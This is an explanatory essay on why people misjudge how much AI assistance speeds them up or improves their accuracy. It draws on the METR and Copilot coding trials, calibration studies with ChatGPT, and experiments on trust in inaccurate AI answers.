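Surveys that ask whether AI saves time often find broad agreement that it does. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, about 95% of 162 respondents reported that AI saved them time, and only about 1% said it made them slower. About a quarter said it cut an eight-hour task to six hours, and many others reported cuts to four or two hours. Each respondent had a different task in mind, and nobody timed any of them. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much time AI saves, though it is good evidence that software workers believe it saves time.

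In a randomised trial, the control arm shows how participants would have done, on average, without AI assistance. To estimate a self-reported effect, researchers can ask everyone in both arms "How long did this take?" or "How many did you get right?" and compare the averages. Each person then has to judge only work they actually did.

### Three ways to agree with the measurements

Self-report can match measured performance in one way and contradict it in another. Suppose researchers time four people on many similar tasks, with and without an AI tool, to estimate how much the tool changed each person's speed. They also ask each person how much faster or slower the tool made them.

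| Person | Measured gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −20% | +10% |
| Ben | −10% | +20% |
| Carla | 0% | +30% |
| Dev | +10% | +40% |
| Average | −5% | +25% |

Bias is the average difference between what people report and what researchers measure. Here it is 25 − (−5) = 30 percentage points.

Correlation shows whether the people who report more did better. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 1 because everyone is wrong by the same amount. A manager could correctly tell from the survey that Dev gained most from the tool.

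Someone deciding whether the tool works needs self-report to agree with measurement on the treatment effect. Here the tool slowed these people down by 5% on average, but they said it made them 25% faster, so self-report has the wrong sign. Self-report can also get the average right while getting individual effects wrong. If the four had reported +10, 0, −10 and −20%, the average would have been exactly right, but the correlation would have been −1 and the manager would have picked Ana.

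In this example people report the gain directly, so the bias and the error in the treatment effect are the same 30 points. They can come apart when people in both arms estimate their own scores:

self-reported effect = measured effect + (bias in the AI arm − bias in the control arm)

If everyone underrates themselves by the same amount, the last two terms cancel and the self-reported effect is correct. They didn't cancel in the letter experiment by Kloft and colleagues, in which the same people worked in both conditions. With the fake AI on, people got about 180 of 200 answers right and estimated 142, a bias of −38. With it off, they got about 179 right and estimated 130, a bias of −49. The self-reported effect was therefore the measured difference of 1 plus the difference in bias of 11, or about 12 to 13 answers after rounding. People greatly underestimated their scores in both conditions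 but still overestimated how much the fake AI helped them.

Papers sometimes treat a correlation between perceived and measured performance as evidence that people judge their own performance accurately. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) found that developers who performed better also rated their performance higher, both with and without AI. The paper concludes that developers can still judge their own performance accurately when they use AI. It presents this as a refinement of the METR trial, in which experienced programmers expected AI to speed them up but it slowed them down. But the two findings are compatible, because developers could, like the four people in the table, know how they compare with one another and still be wrong about how AI affected their performance.

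### How well people judge themselves in general

Psychologists were comparing self-assessments with test results long before AI assistants existed. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, combined 115 samples totalling 36,833 people and found a correlation of 0.30 between how intelligent people thought they were and how they scored on intelligence tests. *Investigating people’s metacognitive insight into their own face abilities* cites a synthesis of research across many fields that found a similar average correlation, 0.29, for other skills.

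With a correlation of 0.30, people's opinions of their own ability predict which of two people will score higher only slightly better than guessing. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher opinion of their own ability will also have the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The mix of people in a study also affects the correlation between self-reported and measured performance. The face paper warns that including people with unusual abilities can inflate it. The same could happen in an AI trial that mixes beginners with experts. Most beginners know that they are beginners, which produces a fairly high correlation even if nobody can tell how well they did compared with others at their level.

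Phones keep exact logs, so studies of phone use can check self-reports against them. In *Likes and impulsivity*, reported and logged screen time correlated at 0.56, which is high for this kind of research, yet 71% of participants overestimated their screen time and only 12% chose the right range. The 319 students in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day, but their logged average was 102.

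People don't always err in the same direction when they report their phone use, so researchers can't correct these reports by subtracting a fixed amount. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites a systematic review in which about as many studies found under-reporting as over-reporting. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis, possibly the same work, in which fewer than 10% of reports came within 5% of the logged time. If people can't accurately report how long they spent on their phones, a trial shouldn't rely on their memory of how often they used an AI tool when software logs could record it.

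### Perceived success after the AI is gone

In the board-game study, participants continued to rate their own performance after the researchers took the AI away. The game was Othello, in which players try to end with the most discs, and the AI was a chatbot that the researchers supplied with the best next move. After one game with or without this help, everyone finished two more alone and rated how successful they had been.

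In the games without AI, perceived success correlated with the number of discs at 0.41. The correlation was almost the same in the group that had used AI earlier (0.41) and the group that never had (0.43). By the same calculation as before, if two players were picked at random, the one who felt more successful would have more discs about 63% of the time. One possible reason the correlation is not higher is that people mean different things by success. For example, a beginner who expected to lose badly may be pleased with a narrow defeat.

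The groups differed more in perceived performance than in measured performance. People who had used the AI earlier rated their success at 2.95 out of 7, compared with 2.51 for those who had not, a statistically significant difference of 0.32 standard deviations. They had only 0.25 more discs per game, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more discs.

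The earlier success with the AI may have made people feel more capable than they were. Or the groups may have contained different kinds of people, since the AI group had to send the chatbot at least five messages and the other group had no such requirement.

Some players noticed the change. Of the four the researchers describe in detail, two did well with the AI and poorly without it. One lowered their self-rated success from 6 to 1, and the other from 7 to 2. A third player lost badly with the AI, complained that it was "not helpful" and gave it the lowest rating of the four, but then tied for the best score in the study when playing without it. The researchers chose these cases because they were extreme, so the cases don't show how common such reactions are. But in a satisfaction survey, the third player would have counted as a failure for the assistant.

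## Why people misjudge how much time AI saves them

People can badly misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues timed experienced programmers on their ordinary work, with and without AI. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

### The METR trial

The 16 programmers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had over a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour and offered no bonus for each finished task, because a bonus could have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards.

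Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and tried to break up anything longer than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomised the tasks, nearly always with a simulated coin flip. This produced 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers provided subscriptions and basic training. On the other tasks, programmers could search the web but not use generative AI. The 19% is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI. The researchers closely analysed recordings of some AI-allowed tasks, and in 16% of those tasks the programmer never prompted a model.

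The outcome was active working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer requested after the programmer submitted the code. Programmers logged this time themselves, so the main outcome is technically self-reported. But they also recorded their screens, which let the researchers check the logs. On the tasks used for this check, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the length of the recordings.

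Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Measurements showed that AI had increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. So for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had taken 80 minutes with it, but they had taken about 119. The researchers also offered outside experts money for accurate predictions, but the experts did no better. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

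### How the researchers calculated the 19%

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, which separates the influence of AI from the difficulty of the task:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here "time" is how long the task took, "AI" is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and "forecast" is how long the programmer had expected the task to take without AI. The constant α sets the baseline, and δ shows how closely actual times follow the forecasts. If δ were 1, a task with double the forecast would take twice as long. The error term covers everything else, such as a bug that was harder to fix than expected.

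β is the effect of AI. Because the equation uses logarithms, this effect is the same percentage change for short and long tasks. The percentage change is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 corresponds to an increase of 19%.

Adjusting for the forecasts matters because the coin flips happened to give the AI condition slightly harder tasks. Programmers forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. A simple comparison of average times would have shown a 34% slowdown. Programmers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so access to AI could not have affected the forecasts. Adjusting for them therefore corrects for some of the difference in difficulty without introducing bias, and it makes the estimate more precise.

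Converting β into a change in average time requires assuming that the error term varies in the same way with and without AI. That would be false if AI made some tasks very quick and others very slow. The researchers checked for this and found no sign of a serious problem.

The evidence that AI slowed these programmers down is fairly weak, because the interval almost reaches zero and one alternative method gave a somewhat wider one. There is much stronger evidence that they overestimated AI's help, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their estimate was too high by about 22 percentage points.

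### What the programmers got wrong

The programmers' forecasts were poor only for work with AI. The actual times in this table are derived from the paper's average of 2.0 hours for all tasks and its simple difference of 34% between conditions.

| | Average forecast | Average actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without AI | 106 minutes | About 101 minutes |
| Tasks with AI | 87 minutes | About 135 minutes |

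They were better at judging which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. As in the earlier example of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, their forecasts had the right order but the wrong average.

The programmers' estimate after the trial is harder to explain, because by then they had logged the time for every task. Someone who knows that a task took 119 minutes and believes AI saved 20% must think it would have taken 149 minutes without AI (119 ÷ 0.8), when it would really have taken 100. Perhaps they revised their view of how hard the tasks were. If a task forecast to take 87 minutes takes 135, the programmer can blame the AI or decide the task was harder than it looked. In the second case, they may even credit AI with keeping the time down to 135 minutes.

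The programmers would not have learned much from their own logs. Each completed about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the total, so an estimate from one person's tasks would have an interval about four times as wide as the full trial's on the logarithmic scale. A typical programmer's log would have been compatible with AI cutting their time by a third or doubling it. People who use AI every day without timing themselves have even less evidence.

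### An underestimate in the GitHub Copilot trial

People can also underestimate how much time AI saves. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. About half had GitHub Copilot. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The clock stopped when the code first passed 12 automated tests.

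Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. Copilot users afterwards estimated that it had helped by an average of 35%.

This was probably an underestimate, but it is less certain than the overestimate in the METR trial. Only 35 people in each arm completed the task and the survey, and the 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, which includes the participants' estimate of 35%. It is also unclear whether they meant 35% less time or 35% more work per hour, because the paper describes their answers as estimates of a gain in productivity. If they meant more work per hour, their estimate corresponds to a time saving of only 26%, compared with the measured 55.8%, and the underestimate was larger than the paper suggests.

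The programmers in the control arm did not use Copilot during the task, but they watched a one-minute video about it and estimated how much it would have helped them. Their average estimate was also 35%, so using the tool for an hour or so seems to have had little effect on people's estimates of how much faster it made them.

Using Copilot seemed to raise the value participants placed on it. The survey asked for the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27.25 among people who had used it and $16.91 in the control arm, a statistically significant difference.

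### Possible explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown in their trial. They found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the programmers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge about the code that the AI lacked. The analysis was exploratory because the trial was too small to test each reason properly. It also leaves largely unexplained why the programmers didn't notice that they were slower.

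People may judge time by effort. If AI makes work less tiring, an hour with it may feel shorter. One programmer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, and the researchers doubt this was only because the programmers misjudged its speed. A tool can be worth having even if it saves no time, so METR's 2026 survey, discussed in a later section, distinguished speed from value. A preference for easier work could explain why people keep using a slow tool, but not why they misjudge the time it saves. To explain the wrong estimates, researchers would have to show that people who found the work easier also overestimated the time saved, and the paper does not test this.

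People may also overlook time spent waiting for the AI and checking its work. In the screen recordings, programmers who were allowed to use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they spent about 4% of it waiting for AI output and 9% reviewing or cleaning up that output. Together, these would take about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so some of the checking produced nothing they could use. The recordings don't show whether the programmers forgot this time when they estimated their savings.

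Successes may be easier to remember than small delays. Suppose AI saves someone two hours on one task but adds 20 minutes to each of nine others. They have lost an hour overall, but they may remember the two hours they saved. One programmer in the trial thought AI had saved him three hours on a tool he had never used before. Another remembered wasting at least an hour on a problem before giving up on AI and solving it himself. Nobody has shown that the successes in this trial were more memorable than the failures.

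Prior belief could explain both why some people overestimate AI's help and why Copilot users underestimated it. Overlooked delays and memorable successes can explain only the overestimates. If people expect AI to save a moderate amount of time and hardly update that view, they will overestimate the saving when AI slows them down and underestimate it when AI saves a lot. The average estimated savings were 20% in the METR trial and 35% in the Copilot trial, much closer together than the measured effects, which were a 19% increase in time and a 56% decrease. The METR programmers' estimates barely changed after weeks of experience, and Copilot users gave the same average estimate as people who had only seen a video. In the experiments with fake AI described earlier, people sometimes rated their performance higher when they merely believed that an AI was helping.

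Prior belief is therefore the best supported of these explanations, but the evidence is indirect because neither trial changed people's expectations to see whether their estimates also changed. A trial could test this by telling a random half of its participants that the tool usually slows people down, then comparing the two halves' estimates.

Becker and colleagues also suggest that optimism about AI helped cause the slowdown. The programmers could stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, so they should have been no slower with it unless they didn't notice or didn't mind. This is plausible, but the main evidence is that they overestimated how much time AI would save them and, later, how much it had saved. The trial did not show that the most optimistic programmers lost the most time.

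### Objections to the METR result

Sixteen programmers is a small sample, but each worked both with and without AI, on 246 tasks in total, which partly makes up for it. The slowdown also persisted under several changes to the analysis. For example, 27 tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, so the researchers had to estimate how long the later changes would take. Even when they assumed an hour for these tasks in one condition and nothing in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. But reanalysing the same tasks can't show whether another 16 programmers would also be slower with AI, and about a quarter of those in the trial were not.

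A brief lack of practice with Cursor does not seem to have been the main reason the programmers were slow. Only 44% had used it before, although 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT. But those with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out up to the first eight tasks each programmer did with AI made little difference.

Long experience with Cursor might still make programmers faster, but the trial had only two experienced users, too few to tell. The paper originally listed one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer corrected their reported Cursor experience to over 100 hours before the study. This programmer had been slower with AI, and including them brought the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

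Another objection is that programmers may have done more work with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when they could use it, although the difference could easily be due to chance, and longer code is not necessarily better. But programmers who said that AI led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work had caused the slowdown.

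The most important limit is the age of the tools. Programmers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and AI coding tools have changed a great deal since then. The 19% figure is for experts using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well, so it is not an estimate of the effect of current tools, even for the same people. METR tried to update it with a later experiment, covered in the section on refusal and dropout.

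People might still misjudge how much time AI saves them even if better tools no longer slow them down, since they wouldn't see how long the task would have taken without AI. But the trial can't show how large the error would be with current tools, or whether people would still overestimate the saving.

### Why other trials find savings

Differences between the two coding trials could explain why AI helped in only one of them. Peng and colleagues' participants wrote a small program from scratch. The METR programmers were modifying existing code and had knowledge of it that the AI lacked, and they slowed down more on tasks they had more experience with. An expert who already knows which line to change gains little from a suggestion and still has to check it.

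A trial of design software also found larger gains among people with less expertise. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written instructions into working designs. The trial included 50 professional designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but usually leave the design work to others. Half of each group could use Figma Make for three changes to a social media app: converting it to dark mode, adding a menu option and creating a pop-up panel for comments. A moderator timed the work until the design matched a reference image.

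Among participants who finished, those with Figma Make took about 20% less time on average across the tasks. Product managers saved about 23 minutes in total, or 35%. Designers saved about seven and a half minutes, but this result was of borderline statistical significance. Another version of the analysis estimated that designers saved only three minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

Figma Make also raised product managers' success rate on the comment panel by 38 percentage points. The timing data cover only people who finished, so they may understate the benefit to product managers. All four researchers work for Figma, although an outside company recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

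The trial also offers a rough check on whether people judge time by effort, because participants rated how easy each task was on a seven-point scale. Product managers with Figma Make rated their tasks 1.4 points easier on average, in line with the time they saved. But designers who used it for the comment panel saved nearly eight minutes, or 26%, and rated the task only 0.3 points easier than the control arm did, a difference that could be due to chance. With 25 designers in each arm, the trial could have missed a modest difference in ease. Still, a company that relied on these ratings alone would have had little reason to think that designers saved time on this task.

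### Belief and computer logs in a diary trial

People can come to believe more strongly in a tool without visibly changing how they work. In *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), researchers mostly from Microsoft studied engineers at a large software company. The randomised comparison included 35 engineers who received GitHub Copilot for three weeks and 29 who were asked not to use AI. Both groups filled in a short diary on working days, answered the same questions about AI before and after, and agreed to let the researchers see data on their work.

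Among engineers who received Copilot, average agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51, and agreement that they liked using them rose from 2.72 to 3.61. Trust in the tools did not change significantly. One diary entry put the productivity gain from Copilot's suggestions at 50%.

The researchers compared how much each arm's computer data had changed since the six weeks before the trial. They found no statistically significant effect on the amount of code changed, the number of changes submitted for review or the time spent in coding software.

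The engineers may still have been right that Copilot was useful. A quarter of those given Copilot said they never used AI during the trial, and a quarter of the control arm said they had used it. Engineers also spent many days in meetings or on other work where Copilot could not help. Both problems would make a real benefit harder to detect, as would the small sample. The logs also did not measure how long each task took, so they could not be used to directly test a claim about time saved.

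The changes in belief need similar caution, because the researchers compared people's answers before and after the trial, not between groups. Answers can change over three weeks for other reasons. For example, engineers in both groups became more likely to say that they had a unique set of technical skills.

### Perceived and measured results across studies

The systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* classified 167 results as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, drawn from 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity with AI coding assistants. The perceived results were positive more often, as the table shows.

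| Type of result | Number of results | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived by developers | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Measured objectively | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |

The perceived and objective results often come from different studies and concern different outcomes, so the gap of 16 percentage points is not an estimate of how much people exaggerate. The researchers also call their statistical test exploratory, because some papers contributed several results that are not independent of one another.

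Most measured results were positive, including almost all of those about time. The slowdown in the METR trial is therefore unusual, and it does not show that people who report saving time usually save none. But their reports are weak evidence of how much time they save.

Of the eight results in these studies on how developers assessed the AI tools, five were negative, mostly because of incorrect output. People can think a tool makes many mistakes and still believe it saves them time.

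## Why people misjudge how accurate AI has made them

People who use AI can misjudge their accuracy as well as their speed. Errors about accuracy are easier to study because researchers can ask participants how many answers they got right and compare their estimates with their actual scores.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. When someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is the average gap between the two:

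overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers correct

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to answer 20 logic questions with ChatGPT's help and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Participants got 65% right. Their confidence averaged 82% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones, or about 81% overall, so they were overconfident by about 16 percentage points.

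Someone can have zero overconfidence and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a person answers ten questions with 90% confidence and ten with 50%, and gets seven right in each set. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but their confidence doesn't help them decide which answers to double-check. Researchers also test whether people are more confident when they are right. One measure is the probability that a person felt surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one. This would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, and it averaged 62% for the ChatGPT users.

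### A reasoning test with ChatGPT

The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. Participants saw each question next to a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o and had to send at least one prompt per question. About three quarters of their prompts were near copies of the question. They scored 13.0 out of 20 on average but believed they had scored 16.5.

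The researchers compared their results with an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, in which 3,543 people answered the same questions without AI and scored 9.5. GPT-4o alone scored 13.7, slightly more than the people using it. Using a statistical model, the researchers calculated that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong as in the earlier study, which suggests that AI makes people more overconfident.

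A second study casts doubt on this. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 more people, half of whom worked without AI, and analysed the results of 452.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 | −0.1 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four questions, so the two biases cancelled when the groups were compared. In their confidence in single answers, people without AI were overconfident by about 27 points, compared with 18 for people with AI. The study therefore shows that AI users overestimate their scores, but not that AI causes the overestimate.

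This comparison has weaknesses too. The researchers say they split the sample in two, but not whether they did so at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush may judge themselves differently from others.

The second study also promised participants a bonus if their estimates were close to their true scores. They still overestimated, so lack of motivation is probably not the main reason.

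Participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, one of the researchers calls this "a very striking effect". But the correlation was only about 0.2 in both studies, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may overrate their test score for the same reason. The result is weak evidence that knowing about AI makes people worse at judging their own performance, and there is no sign that it makes them better.

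The researchers also concluded that AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of weak performers to overestimate themselves most. They based this on a model that adjusts for random error and for the maximum score of 20, which prevents someone who scored 16 from overestimating by more than four. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, so Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, was wrong to interpret the conclusion as meaning that weak and strong performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts.

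### Film questions chosen to make the AI wrong

People can become much more overconfident when the AI is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI for advice, and the rest had no AI.

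The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In all but the first experiment, participants saw answers the researchers had saved earlier.

Across the experiments, and without payment for accuracy, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Only one experiment measured confidence. In that experiment:

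| | Mean confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 29.6% | 28% | About 2 points |
| With AI | 75.9% | 10% | About 66 points |

The AI cut the number of correct answers by almost two thirds, but it would have appeared to help a great deal if the trial had measured only confidence.

Accuracy fell because the researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong, so the fall doesn't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the six questions right. The rise in confidence is more informative, but it was not necessarily unreasonable, because participants didn't know how the questions had been chosen. If an AI usually gets three in four film questions right, 76% is a sensible level of confidence in its answer to a typical one. The experiment shows that people did not notice when the AI was less accurate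 than they expected.

People with AI were also much less likely to say "I don't know". In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with AI declined 6%. When the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. People with AI attempted more questions but gave fewer correct answers in total, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right on their own.

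### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people can recognise poor medical advice. They took 150 patients' questions, with doctors' replies, from the telemedicine site HealthTap and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 44% of the AI answers as low accuracy.

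In one experiment, 96 people rated answers from doctors and AI without knowing who had written them. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow the advice.

The "low accuracy" group included any answer that got three "maybe" ratings and one "yes", even though no physician had called it wrong. Participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, so the experiment measured their trust in the text, not how accurate they thought they were with AI's help. But because participants did not know which answers came from an AI, faith in AI cannot explain why they trusted the poor ones.

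Another experiment asked 98 people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. They rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

### From a fluent answer to misplaced confidence

According to a common account, people become overconfident with AI because its fluent answers spare them the effort that normally signals a hard question. In this account, users also cannot check the content, never learn whether it was right, and credit the AI's work to themselves. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

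Fluent explanations persuade people. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and elsewhere, showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned people to see its predictions in one of four forms. The table compares two of these forms, a prediction shown only with the AI's confidence level and a prediction that a language model explained in writing.

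| Change in accuracy with AI | Bare prediction | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| All photographs | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation came out ahead overall only because the AI was right so often. If p is the share of photographs the AI gets right, and the changes in the table stay the same at every p, the two forms are equally good when:

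13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) = 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.58, so people would do better without the explanation if the AI were right less than 58% of the time. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, though, because a written explanation also contains reasons that a prediction alone lacks.

An AI's explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer. After they read its explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy was 48.8%.

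The evidence that AI reduces people's sense of difficulty is weak. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites 2005 work by Koriat and Bjork, which predates chatbots and found strong overconfidence when study material felt fluent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, but it is a review, not an experiment. If AI reduced the sense of difficulty, its users should be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They were not in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, where the measure described earlier was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without it. Participants in the first study also rated the questions as slightly harder after using ChatGPT than they had expected.

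There is much better evidence that people often cannot check the content. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer two-option science and logic questions, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, sometimes the false one. In the last conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 82% of students when it argued for the false answer and 76% when it argued for the true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students' confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

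The students had felt unsure about these questions, which made them easier to persuade. But people often consult an AI because they are unsure. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, participants were also poor at picking out the correct conditions from a chatbot's suggestions.

Jones and colleagues also tested what happens when people never learn the right answer. In their first experiment, students saw the correct answer after every conversation. A model that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 95% of students in the fifth, compared with 61% for one that had always been wrong. Across the four experiments, people who received feedback adopted a reliable model's answer 67% of the time and an unreliable model's answer 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people trusted the unreliable model at least as much as the reliable one.

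It is less clear that people credit the AI's work to themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people who had searched the internet overrated how well they could explain things. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who relied more on an AI's advice gained confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. This is only a correlation, because the study did not assign people to rely on the advice. Students may also mistake assisted work for learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI did not recognise that they later did worse without it.

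Fernandes and colleagues' first study has evidence against this part of the account. Before the test, participants guessed that they would get 11.6 of the 20 questions right without AI. After answering all 20 with ChatGPT, they still guessed 11.6. But their estimate of how many ChatGPT would get right on its own rose from 16.5 to 17.7, when its true average was 13.7. They seem to have overestimated their joint score mainly because they overrated the AI.

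People may assume that an AI is right about four times out of five and fail to notice when it isn't. This would fit the evidence on time, where people's estimates seemed to follow what they already believed about AI. Average confidence was about 81% on the reasoning test, where GPT-4o alone got 68% of the questions right, and 76% on the film questions, where the AI was nearly always wrong. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. If people do make this assumption, better AI would reduce overconfidence without making anyone better at judging their own accuracy. Someone who copied 20 correct answers from an AI but believed they got 17 right would be underestimating their score.

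### When people notice errors

People are better at resisting wrong advice when they feel sure of their own answer, though this protects them only if their confidence is justified. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that conflicted with the person's answer. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern.

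Expertise should help more, since an expert can check the content. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. The physicians benefited from the AI's help and, unlike the public, were not misled by written explanations when the AI was wrong. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, lead researcher Orson Xu suggests this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

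The contrast between physicians and the public is less clear than it looks, because the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease in their own words, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, whereas the public started at about 70% and could lose far more. Both groups still did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis.

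Resisting advice also lowers accuracy. The AI was right in about 79% of the physicians' cases, but with its help their first choice was right only about 33% of the time. They must have rejected a lot of good advice, or at least ranked it below their own first idea. The public would have scored 83% by accepting every prediction, but scored 76% with the AI's help.

Over-reliance is therefore only half of the problem, and a trial can't measure it by counting how often people accept the AI's answer. Researchers need to separate the cases by whether the AI was right:

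- over-reliance = share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept
- under-reliance = share of the AI's right answers that people reject

Someone who accepts everything the AI suggests has 100% over-reliance and no under-reliance. An AI tool that makes people more trusting will reduce under-reliance and raise over-reliance, and whether accuracy improves depends on how often the AI is right.

### Whether feedback and displayed uncertainty help

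Feedback has the best evidence of any remedy, but it only partly works. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, a model that had been wrong four times in a row, with the correct answer shown each time, still persuaded 61% of students in the next conversation. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, because these were the questions students felt least sure about. Students noticed that this model was often wrong, but they could not tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

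Feedback is also slower and less clear outside the laboratory. Someone who follows an AI's career advice may wait years for the result, and even then they won't know how much the advice contributed to it.

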